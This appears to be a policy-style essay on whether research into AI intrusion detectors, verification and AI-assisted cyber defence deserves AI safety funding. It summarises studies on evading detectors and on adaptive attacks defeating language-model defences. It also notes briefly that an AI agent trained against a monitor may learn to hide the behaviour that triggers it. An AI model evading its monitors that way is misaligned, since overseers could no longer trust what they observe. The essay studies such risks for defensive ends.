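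Their classifier is a large set of if-then rules, each of which raises or lowers the score by some amount. During training, a solver searches all possible inputs for a pair that violates the property. In one example, a web page with three background processes scored as less suspicious than the same page with one. The training program then adds a constraint that rules out the violation, adjusts the rules, and runs the solver again. The process ends when the solver proves that no violation remains or when the constraints cannot be satisfied together.

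The team chose some of the properties by studying what attackers pay for. In 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum, accounts with names of up to four characters cost an average of $1,598, compared with $298 for longer names. Accounts with more followers also cost more. The team therefore required that an account's suspicion score never rise when it gains followers. A spammer who wants to use that feature to lower the score has to buy an account with more followers. This guarantee is more realistic than a limit on distance because it reflects what evasion costs.

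The loss in accuracy varied. With all five properties, the classifier for spam accounts caught 81.6% of them, compared with 87.0% for a standard model, and its false positive rate rose only from 2.3% to 2.4%. With four properties, a classifier for web pages that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency still caught every such page, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. A tenfold rise like that would give the utility about 100,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. Training also took much longer. The median time ranged from 25 minutes to three days depending on the dataset, compared with about a minute for a standard model.

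Requiring a detector to be monotonic can make some false alarms unavoidable, as the two-input detector shows. It isn't monotonic, because raising *x*₂ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0. If the vendor retrains it so that extra messages never lower the score, and it still flags the intruder at (1.0, 0.5), it must also flag every machine at (1.0, 1.0). The intruder can then no longer escape detection by sending extra messages. But if busy operators often send that mixture of traffic, the detector will flag them too, and more training data can't change this.

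The method also suits some models better than others. Chen and colleagues verified their properties for sets of rules. They also trained neural networks on local versions of the properties, and attacks found violations in most of them. Nobody knows whether the properties hold for the remaining few.

The utility could ask for guarantees about the software around the model as well as the model, and the table gives examples of both. A bounded response limits what the tool can do after it flags something, and "no bypass" means traffic can't avoid the detector.

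| Property | Example for the utility | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Extra routine messages never lower the score | Whether the attack scored high enough to begin with |
| Stability | A different port number alone moves the score by at most 0.1 | Attacks that change several features |
| Bounded response | The tool cuts off at most one controller at a time, for at most ten minutes | Whether the cut-off was justified |
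| No bypass | No command reaches a controller until the detector has scored it | Whether the score was right |

The first two properties require a proof about the learned model, while the other two concern ordinary code, as in ARIA's output mediation example. For version (c), a bounded response is probably the most valuable of the four. With a ten-minute limit, the operators would regain control of the pump without anyone driving to the station. Any intruder would also regain access, so the utility would have to decide which risk was worse.

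### Proofs about ordinary security code

Verification has achieved much more with ordinary software, mainly because people can specify what the software should do. Two verified examples are seL4, a microkernel (a small operating-system core that keeps programs from interfering with one another), and CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into instructions a processor can run. CompCert's central requirement is that the translated program behave as the original does, which is demanding but can be stated without referring to anybody's intentions.

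The early proofs took years of work. According to ARIA, verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. At seL4's rate, one engineer would need almost six years to verify 2,000 lines of code around the utility's detector, which few vendors would pay for.

AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, which verifies programs in the widely used language Rust, and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use to check proofs. Adding a description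 in plain English made no significant difference. On a narrower test of Dafny verification, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. These scores date from September 2025 and probably understate what AI can do now, because models have improved considerably since.

However, Bursuc and colleagues supplied the specifications. Even with a model that finds proofs faster, the utility will still have to define what counts as an attack, although the model may help engineers to write and check more of the narrower properties. The clearest gains are likely to be in the code that surrounds the learned model. The program that reads incoming packets is a good candidate, because it handles data that an intruder may have written. A flaw there could let the intruder take over the detector, including, in version (c), its power to cut off pumps.

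Even that proof would depend on the layers beneath it. ARIA notes that a compiler can introduce vulnerabilities when it translates correct source code, and that attackers can also exploit the hardware. It wants to extend proofs down through these layers, so that each proof removes a whole class of attacks. For the packet reader, engineers could at least state the requirement at every layer, for example that no packet can make the program read or write memory outside its own area. They could then prove it without deciding which packets are malicious.

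## Whether results survive an attacker and carry over to other AI systems

Proofs cover only part of what a learned detector does, so most of the evidence about it comes from tests. A good test result may become less reliable if the water utility later replaces its controllers, or if an intruder studies the detector to look for a way around it. The people running a safety programme that excludes attackers need to know what they can still learn from testing such a tool. If the programme aims to make AI in general safer, they will also want to know whether the lessons apply to other systems.

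### Natural shift, attacker-driven shift and evasion

Natural distribution shift can happen without an attacker, for example when the utility buys new pumps or upgrades its network's encryption. Attackers also cause shift by writing new malware and adopting new tools, often without any particular detector in mind. In evasion, the attacker targets one specific detector.

Let *Q* be the distribution of attacks that the detector meets. Its miss rate is

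β = P(*f*(*x*) < τ), with *x* drawn from *Q*.

Natural and attacker-driven shift do not depend on which detector the utility has bought. Under evasion, however, *Q* depends on the detector *f*, so an intruder sends different traffic if the utility installs a different one. A test on recorded attacks can therefore rank two detectors wrongly, because the one that misses fewer recorded attacks may be easier to fool.

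Suppose a detector misses 10% of ordinary attacks, and a share *a* of attackers adapt to it and always evade it. The overall miss rate is 0.1(1 − *a*) + *a*, which is 14.5% if 5% of attackers adapt and 55% if half do. The rate may be near 14.5% for an office that mostly receives mass-produced malware and above 55% for a water utility that interests a foreign government.

Testers can therefore separate safety under ordinary conditions from resistance to attack when they measure false alarms, but only partly when they measure missed attacks. To measure false alarms, they can run the detector on harmless traffic from before and after a change of equipment. To measure missed attacks, they have to keep the attacks the same, for instance by mixing the same recorded attacks into both sets of traffic. This is a sound way to measure how much the utility's own changes weaken the detector, but it doesn't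 predict how many intruders will get through.

| Change | Example at the utility | Test | Could a programme that excludes adversaries study it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | New controllers alter the timing of harmless traffic | Compare traffic from before and after, with the same recorded attacks in both | Yes |
| Attacker-driven shift | A new family of malware reaches the control room | Train on older attacks and test on newer ones | Probably, if the project measures decay and doesn't try to harden the detector |
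| Evasion | An intruder pads the traffic until the score drops below τ | Have someone who knows the detector try to get past it | No |

NSF's call excluded work on securing learned systems against adversaries, but researchers it funded later took part in a workshop that defined safety more broadly. Rajeev Alur organised the workshop at the University of Pennsylvania. Its report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), groups the participants' definitions under safety with respect to the system's state, to adversaries and to people. These definitions describe how researchers use the word "safety", and they don't oblige a funder to pay for everything it covers. The participants also complained that much research on robustness assumes narrow and artificial attackers.

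The US National Academies argue that in most safety-critical applications, natural changes such as bad weather matter more than malicious ones, and that a verifier often can't describe these natural changes as small changes to an image. They suggest training a generative model to imitate them and then verifying the system against that model. A utility could try the same with changes of equipment if it had records of enough of them.

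### Malware scores in time order

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had done well at tasks such as recommending products but was rare in working intrusion detectors. They answered partly that machine learning is best at finding activity similar to its training data, whereas an anomaly detector has to find activity unlike that data. They also pointed to the consequences of errors, the variety of normal traffic and the lack of good test data.

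In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much a common testing mistake had inflated the scores of malware classifiers. Most researchers shuffled apps from different years before dividing them into training and test sets. Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, to train and test two well-known classifiers. When they shuffled the apps, the classifiers had F₁ scores of 0.91 and 0.83. The F₁ score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of malware caught, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. When they trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

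Malware comes in families of close relatives, which explains much of the gap. After shuffling, the training set usually contains a relative of each malicious app in the test set, whereas a real scanner has no examples of families that will first appear next year.

An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the decline. With 90% malware in both the training and test sets, the two classifiers scored 0.94 and 0.96 even when trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. A program that flagged every app would score about 0.95 on the same mixture, because 90% of its alarms would be right and it would miss no malware. At 10% malware, that program would score 0.18.

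These apps are about a decade old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how a scanner on sale in 2026 would perform, but the problem persists. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, found that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining. Researchers now also use time-ordered testing for network traffic. *FlowCLIP* (2026), for example, trains every model on earlier traffic and tests it on later traffic.

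A researcher can run such a test without attacking anything, but the result mixes natural shift with attacker-driven shift. Android changed between 2014 and 2016, and so did the people writing malware for it. To isolate the natural shift, a safety programme would need to measure false alarms on harmless apps separately.

### Faults in published studies

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common faults, including ignoring time order. Every paper had at least three. In 90%, the data at least partly misrepresented the real problem. In 73%, the model was trained with information it would not have in use, such as data from the future. More than half had an unsuitable threat model, tested only in a laboratory or used an unsuitable measure of performance. The papers discussed only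 22% of the faults found in them.

Arp and colleagues also show how a fault in the data can produce a good score. Researchers often take harmless Android apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. When both kinds came from Google's store, one classifier caught 85% of the malware instead of 96%, although its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so the classifier had partly learned where apps came from.

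The utility's vendor could easily make the same mistake by training the detector on harmless traffic from water utilities and attacks from a university laboratory. The model might then learn to recognise the laboratory's traffic rather than signs of an attack. If so, it would do very well on the vendor's test set but miss an intruder working from the control room.

Larger models have not ended these problems. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that used language models for security tasks or studied the models' own security and safety. Every paper had at least one of the nine faults they checked for. In 65% of the papers, test data had leaked, or had probably leaked, into training. When the researchers deliberately leaked 20% of the test data to models that look for software flaws, the F₁ score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11.

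On average, papers on generative AI safety had 19.8% of the nine faults, and papers on language model security had 19.9%. The safety papers came from security and software conferences, so they may not be typical of AI safety research. Still, the similarity is a reason to think that good evaluation practice in one field would help in the other.

### Foundation models for network traffic

Researchers have tried to solve the shortage of labelled attacks with foundation models, which first learn general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled traffic and then train on a smaller labelled set. Most recent tests measure how well these models identify the application or website behind encrypted traffic, which is easier to label than attacks. The results are therefore indirect evidence about intrusion detectors.

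Reported accuracies for some of these models were as high as 98%. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, traced much of that success to how researchers split the data. Most earlier studies had put packets from the same flow (one conversation between two machines) in both the training and test sets, so a model could recognise the conversation instead of the website. When Zhao and colleagues kept each flow entirely in one set, accuracy barely reached 40%. That is far better than guessing among 120 websites, but a much simpler model did at least as well as any of the foundation models.

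In *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025) examined the internal representations of four such models. The models represented very different network flows in similar ways, with an average similarity of 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Correcting this and other weaknesses raised F₁ scores by up to 0.35 without changing the architecture, so at least some of the poor performance was avoidable.

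Newer work has partly reversed the 2025 result. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, kept flows together and hid the network addresses that had given other models an easy clue. Their new training method beat simple models by 6 to 31 percentage points on four public tasks, which shows that pretraining on traffic can work.

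But Liu and colleagues found that their model depends heavily on a small part of the traffic. An encrypted conversation begins with a handshake, in which the two machines agree on keys and send some information unencrypted. Scrambling the contents of the first packet, which carried part of the handshake, cut accuracy from 90% to 61%, while scrambling the other four packets cut it only to 89%.

Handshakes are changing as websites adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Colossus with Feet of Clay*, visited 195 websites using both the old and new methods of agreeing on keys. The new method increases the key data a browser sends from 32 bytes to 1,216. One foundation model trained on the old traffic fell from 93% accuracy to 63% on the new traffic, and another fell from 100% to 36%. Both did about as well as before when trained on the new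 traffic, so it still contained the information they needed, in a different form.

This is a nearly pure case of natural shift, because the websites and the browser stayed the same and nobody was trying to fool the model. Li and colleagues did not test the newer method, which might cope better. A programme that excludes adversaries could fund this kind of experiment on the utility's detector, and it might find that a routine encryption upgrade harms the detector more than a year of new malware does.

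### Changes that working malware allows

A tester who changes a detector's input numbers directly may produce a combination that no real program could have. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the altered program must still do its job and look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code. Similarly, an intruder at the utility can add messages but can't remove the command that stops the pump.

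These conditions did not protect the classifiers that Pierazzi and colleagues tested. The team automatically altered malicious Android apps by adding material from harmless ones, and got every app they tried past both a standard classifier and a hardened version of it. Each app took a few minutes on average. They assumed an attacker who knew the classifier completely. This is a sensible worst case, but most criminals would know less.

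The hardened classifier was also worse at catching malicious apps that nobody had altered. It caught 69% of 5,952 such apps, while the standard classifier caught 90%. Hardening forced the attacker to make more changes, but the scanner would have lost about a fifth of its detections, and this attacker could still get past it. A safety programme that tested only unaltered apps could not tell how easily an attacker could evade either classifier.

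Although several of them had worked on *TESSERACT*, Pierazzi and colleagues deliberately shuffled their apps instead of keeping them in time order. With a time-ordered test, they could not have told whether an app escaped detection because of their modifications or because malware in general had changed over time. They left open how the two effects are related.

### From spam filters to chatbots

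Research on evasion began with security tools. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who adapts to it. Images became the main subject after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. Also in 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues used one method to evade both an image classifier for handwritten digits and a security classifier for malicious PDF files.

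Little of the later research on attacks against machine learning dealt with malware. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on such attacks over six years, of which only about 40 were about malware. Anyone applying that research to security tools therefore has to check whether its assumptions hold for programs and network traffic.

Testing against an attacker who adapts has carried over better to other AI systems. Arp and colleagues consider such tests mandatory for security systems that use machine learning, and recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the system works. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences this way, all meant to stop people from manipulating language models. The developers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of the defences, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against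 most of them.

AI developers also use classifiers to look for misuse. If harmful conversations are as rare as attacks on the utility, the same base-rate problem may make most of a monitor's alarms false. *Science of Safe AI* notes that the right answer isn't available when a monitor runs, so developers, too, may never learn which harmful conversations the monitor missed.

The trained detectors carry over much less well. A model trained on packet sizes and timings is no use for reading conversations. A result may not even carry over between versions of the same product. Evertz and colleagues tried a set of attacks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI language model, and the attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one and 16.1% on the other. A utility that uses a language-model agent to sift alerts would need to repeat its tests whenever the supplier updated the model.

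### Where the comparison breaks down

Traffic and malware detectors often work from a list of measurements, while a chatbot takes in language. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an attacker who knows an image or text model can calculate which changes to the input would help the attack. With software, the attacker usually has to search for changes that work, because there is no direct way to turn a list of measurements that would evade the detector back into a working program. A test that finds the worst input for a language model may therefore not help in testing a malware scanner.

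Attackers also face different limits when they target a security tool than when they target a chatbot. Altered malware must still run, and an altered command to a pump must still reach it. Someone trying to get a dangerous answer from a chatbot can reword the request in almost any way, as long as the answer is still useful. A defence that relies on what malware can't change may therefore have no equivalent for a chatbot.

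*Bias in the Shadows* (2026) points out that AI researchers have developed ways to detect shortcuts in models for images and text, but that these methods don't transfer easily to network data because the data are so different. Methods developed for network data would presumably be hard to transfer to image and text models too.

A larger difference is that a detector has a fixed task, deciding whether an event is an attack, and an investigator can often check its answer later. There is no single right answer to check for an AI agent that writes software, sends messages and buys things. Participants at the Pennsylvania workshop asked how to define safety for agents that use other software, and whether a guarantee was feasible. Research on the utility's detector won't answer those questions. It is more likely to help with a narrow part of an AI system, such as a classifier that checks each request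 for signs of misuse.

Another difference is that the opponent may be the developer's own AI agent, which the developer can inspect and retrain, whereas a utility can't do either to an intruder. This is an advantage, but it brings a risk that network security doesn't have. If the developer trains the agent to avoid the monitor's alarms, the agent may learn to hide the behaviour that triggers them instead of stopping it.

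An applicant who wants safety funding for a detector because the work will help with other AI systems should therefore say which part will carry over. A new way to measure decay over time seems more likely to carry over than a better packet classifier. The programme could ask the applicant to try the method on a second system, such as a misuse monitor for a chatbot, during the grant and to report the result even if the method fails.

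## Whether better AI defence reduces the danger from AI

An applicant whose detector has little in common with other AI systems can still argue that AI makes attackers stronger, so anything that stops attackers makes AI less dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues brought cyber defence into AI safety research partly on these grounds. For the argument to justify spending an AI safety budget on a defensive tool, four claims have to be true:

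- Attacks that use AI are becoming more common or more damaging.
- The tool reduces the losses from them.
- Safety funding produces something that companies and other public programmes would not produce anyway, or not as soon.
- The work helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

People also use "AI defence" for different activities. At the water utility, one team might use a language model to find flaws in the pump controllers' software, another might prove that the software has no flaws of a certain kind, and a third might install the intrusion detector. Success at one is not evidence of success at the others. A model that finds 100 flaws in the software may be useless at noticing an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

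### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers use frameworks in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses. These frameworks are cheap to run, and they are faster and more thorough than a person working without them. Attackers reportedly used the best known, Artex, against the European Commission in October. A security firm has counted 8,105 machines running such frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

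Google investigated an intruder who used a coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) adds that, as of September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. That fits the NCSC's May 2025 forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027.

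The forecast may not hold much longer. In tests by the AI Security Institute, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed run, without human help or a route that the testers had planted. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

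Attackers are clearly using AI more, but how much extra damage this causes is less clear, because some would otherwise have attacked by hand. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Those totals include attacks made without AI, and the year ended just before the rise in AI use began. AI-assisted attacks may also become harder to count. The current frameworks are easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

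The NCSC also believes that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents look for default or leaked passwords, badly configured services and weak interfaces between programs. If the utility's controllers still have their factory passwords, changing them would probably do more good than buying a detector, and it would cause no false alarms. The utility should therefore do the basics first, but it still needs detection, because the NCSC's advice on good practice includes detailed logging and planting false credentials that set off an alarm when somebody uses them.

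### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that fixing flaws was much harder than finding them.

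Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part of this work. By 2 November, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, the people who look after the software, and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched.

VulnCheck, a security company, counted far fewer fixes than Anthropic. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German trade site, explains that Anthropic's figure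 of 629 is higher because it includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. Anthropic's figure is therefore the better measure of repairs, and it means maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws, although only 4% were marked "fixed".

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. Over the next five months and a little more, the share patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

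These totals leave out what Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report flaws. It sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. The maintainers then have to do the checking. By early November, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. According to VulnCheck, they had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other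 nine. KIberblick, which runs its own small search for flaws and checks each one before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. KIberblick is promoting its own service, but the figure suggests that more checking and repair would now do more good than a better tool for finding flaws.

A patch reduces losses only if people install it and attackers would otherwise have exploited the flaw. VulnCheck identified 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. Garrity infers that the findings are of little use to attackers. But the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the important flaws before attackers found them, as Glasswing intends.

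An intrusion detector doesn't depend on maintainers, so the backlog of patches is no reason to doubt it. A vendor also can't cite Mozilla's 271 fixes as evidence that its detector works.

### Software that favours defenders

At present, defenders have to secure every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one chain of flaws that works. ARIA argues that this advantage is not fundamental and comes from the way people build software. Its argument runs as follows:

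1. An attacker who works purely over a network can only send data.
2. The data does harm by driving code into a state that its designers did not intend.
3. Engineers can, in principle, specify which states are acceptable and prove that the code never leaves them.
4. If they succeed, the attacker has nothing left to find in that code.

A defender who relies on patching removes flaws one at a time and has to keep finding them faster than attackers do. A proof rules out a whole class of flaws at once, so even a more capable attacking model can't find a flaw of that kind. This argument is convincing for a single component with a correct specification, running on hardware that behaves as the proof assumes.

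The argument is less convincing as an estimate of how much harm proofs would prevent, because it covers only pure cyber. ARIA estimates that pure cyber, which excludes routes such as phishing, misconfiguration and compromised suppliers, makes up 30–40% of attack costs. Because ARIA puts the worldwide cost of cyberattacks at several trillion pounds a year, it values a robust solution at a trillion or more.

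That value is closer to a ceiling than a forecast. Let *p* be the share of losses that come from pure cyber, *c* the fraction of those losses that proofs prevent, and *m* the fraction of the saving that disappears because attackers switch to phishing or another route. Total losses then fall by

*p* · *c* · (1 − *m*).

If *p* is 35%, proofs prevent half of those losses, and attackers cancel 40% of that saving by using other routes, total losses fall by 10.5%. On ARIA's figures, that would still save hundreds of billions of pounds a year. ARIA also expects some benefit on the other routes, because defenders could concentrate their limited resources there.

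The 30–40% range is uncertain. One of the two reports ARIA cites for it, Verizon's annual study of data breaches, gives the share of breaches that begin in each way, not the share of costs. These shares are equal only if a breach that starts with a software flaw costs about as much as any other. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that the share of breaches in Verizon's data that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31% in a year. If AI is making flaws easier to exploit, *p* may keep rising, which would strengthen ARIA's case.

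But that case doesn't cover much of what the NCSC saw this autumn. A proof about a program's code doesn't protect against a leaked password, and usually doesn't protect against a badly configured service. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with the exploitation of public-facing applications, the exploitation of remote services, phishing, or the misuse of valid accounts. Proofs could prevent some attacks of the first two kinds, but phishing and account misuse can succeed even when the code works as designed.

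A good detector might catch some of these attacks, but ARIA's argument provides no evidence that any detector does.

### Measuring the effect of detection

In January 2024 the NCSC expected better detection and design, both helped by AI, to offset AI's effect on the threat, but it said more work was needed to understand how far this would limit the threat. ITPro reports that the NCSC's Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations in a year that intruders might have compromised them. That figure doesn't measure how many losses the warnings prevented. Anthropic has described how Mythos helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but this is a single case, and Anthropic makes the model.

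Comparing organisations with and without a detector would be misleading, because buyers tend to be larger and richer, and attackers may target them more. A detector also reveals break-ins that would otherwise go unrecorded, so a working detector may raise an organisation's incident count.

A fairer test would give organisations the tool in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. Britain may be able to do this with Cyber Shield, a five-year programme to build automated defence on a national scale. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the NCSC will supply the core platform and data, and industry will build the tools.

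The test would have to be large, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose 5% of organisations have one each year and the tool halves that. With 100 organisations in each group, evaluators would expect five incidents without the tool and two or three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 900 organisations in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. Response time is easier to study, because testers can stage attacks and time how long each organisation takes to stop them.

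Response time also matters more when attackers use AI. If an alarm from version (a) goes off at ten in the evening and staff read it at eight the next morning, a six-hour campaign will have ended four hours earlier. Versions (b) and (c) act immediately. Faster attacks therefore give the utility a reason to move from version (a), which is the least likely to hurt anyone, to the versions that can block an operator's command or cut off a pump.

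David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, sees the risk of breaking things as the main obstacle to automated defence. Attackers can let an AI agent experiment without worrying much about what it breaks, but defenders can't. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence struggles to keep up, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He wants more research into how to prove that supposedly low-risk defensive actions really are low risk, for example by using AI to analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect.

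Engineers at the utility might establish that only four computers legitimately need to send commands to the pumps. A tool that blocked commands from every other machine could then act at once without stopping a legitimate order, and nobody would have to define "malicious" or trust the learned model. The rule would not stop an intruder who had taken over one of the four computers, and the engineers would have to check it again whenever the network changed. Still, proving that a fast response is harmless is verification work, and the speed of AI-assisted attacks makes it more urgent. This is a better reason for a safety programme to be interested in the detector than the hope of catching a few more intruders.

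### What others would pay for anyway

Companies already sell detectors, so a safety funder needs a reason to think the market will provide less protection than the public needs. There are several plausible reasons. If an attack stops a water utility's pumps, the utility pays for repairs but the town goes without water, so the utility may spend less on protection than the town would like. Buyers also find it hard to judge how well a detector works, so vendors have less incentive to make improvements that customers can't see. And nobody has to pay open-source maintainers to fix flaws, however many companies use their software.

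Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, agrees that organisations spend too little on security. He says in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that for decades "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap." But low spending is a stronger argument for regulation or subsidies than for research, because a utility that won't pay for the detectors on sale in 2026 won't be any safer if a laboratory invents a better one.

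Other public money is available. ITPro reports that the British government has put £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield and £70 million into a centre for finding vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the economy. The £130 million total is more than six times the size of ARIA's cybersecurity call.

Some funders require added value. The AI Security Institute gives priority to severe risks that depend on cutting-edge AI, and to work where government-backed research "actually adds value that others can't provide", as its chief information security officer put it in The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. ARIA looks for capabilities that are unlikely to exist without its help. It has dropped its machine learning track, which no longer met that test.

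One way to apply this test is to estimate how much sooner funding would get the result to the public. Suppose a better detection model would prevent £2 million of losses a year, and vendors would release something equivalent within six months anyway. Funding it would add about £1 million of benefit. A method for proving that automatic responses are safe might prevent the same losses each year, but if vendors would take five more years to develop it, funding it would add £10 million.

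General-purpose models are improving so quickly that the six-month case is probably common for work that depends mainly on a better model. The delay is likely to be longer for work whose results everyone can use for free, such as a public trial of whether detection reduces losses. A vendor that ran such a trial would pay the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit, and the result might embarrass the vendor.

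### Research that attackers can use

The frameworks behind this autumn's attacks began as tools to help security testers find weaknesses before criminals did. Martin reports the NCSC's view that they caused the rise in attacks by making existing methods faster and cheaper, without giving a typical attacker any new capability.

Finding flaws carries the most obvious risk, because a description of an unpatched flaw is as useful to an attacker as to a maintainer. Anthropic reports flaws privately and withholds the details for a time, but secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the same flaw. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If maintainers and other researchers can find the same flaws, attackers probably can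 too.

Publishing a fix creates a different risk because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic notes that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are public but only patched by some owners. A browser may update itself overnight, but a utility may have to wait to install a fix until it can safely take a pump out of service.

A completed proof gives an attacker little except a list of its assumptions. A failed proof attempt can be more useful, because the verifier may produce an input that breaks the software. Detectors fall between the two in their usefulness to an attacker. Anyone who can buy a detector can test malware against it in private. Research on evasion, such as Pierazzi and colleagues' automatic modification of Android apps, can also save an attacker work if the researchers release their code.

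A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a piece of research cuts the share of attacks that succeed by a fraction *d*, but attackers' use of it raises the number of attacks by a fraction *a*. The number of successful attacks changes by a factor of

(1 + *a*)(1 − *d*),

so the research does good overall only if *d* is greater than *a*/(1 + *a*). A 25% rise in attacks would cancel out a 20% cut in the success rate.

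The benefit and the harm may also fall on different people. Suppose a new detector halves the success rate of attacks, but only 40% of organisations install it, and the published research leads to 10% more attacks on everyone. If all the organisations faced the same risk beforehand, successful attacks fall by 12% overall. They fall by 45% among organisations with the detector and rise by 10% among the rest. According to techUK, the NCSC warns that organisations defending themselves with AI are already pulling further ahead of poorly protected ones. A funder could reduce the harm to organisations without the detector by withholding attack code, or by favouring fixes to shared software that every utility receives with its next update.
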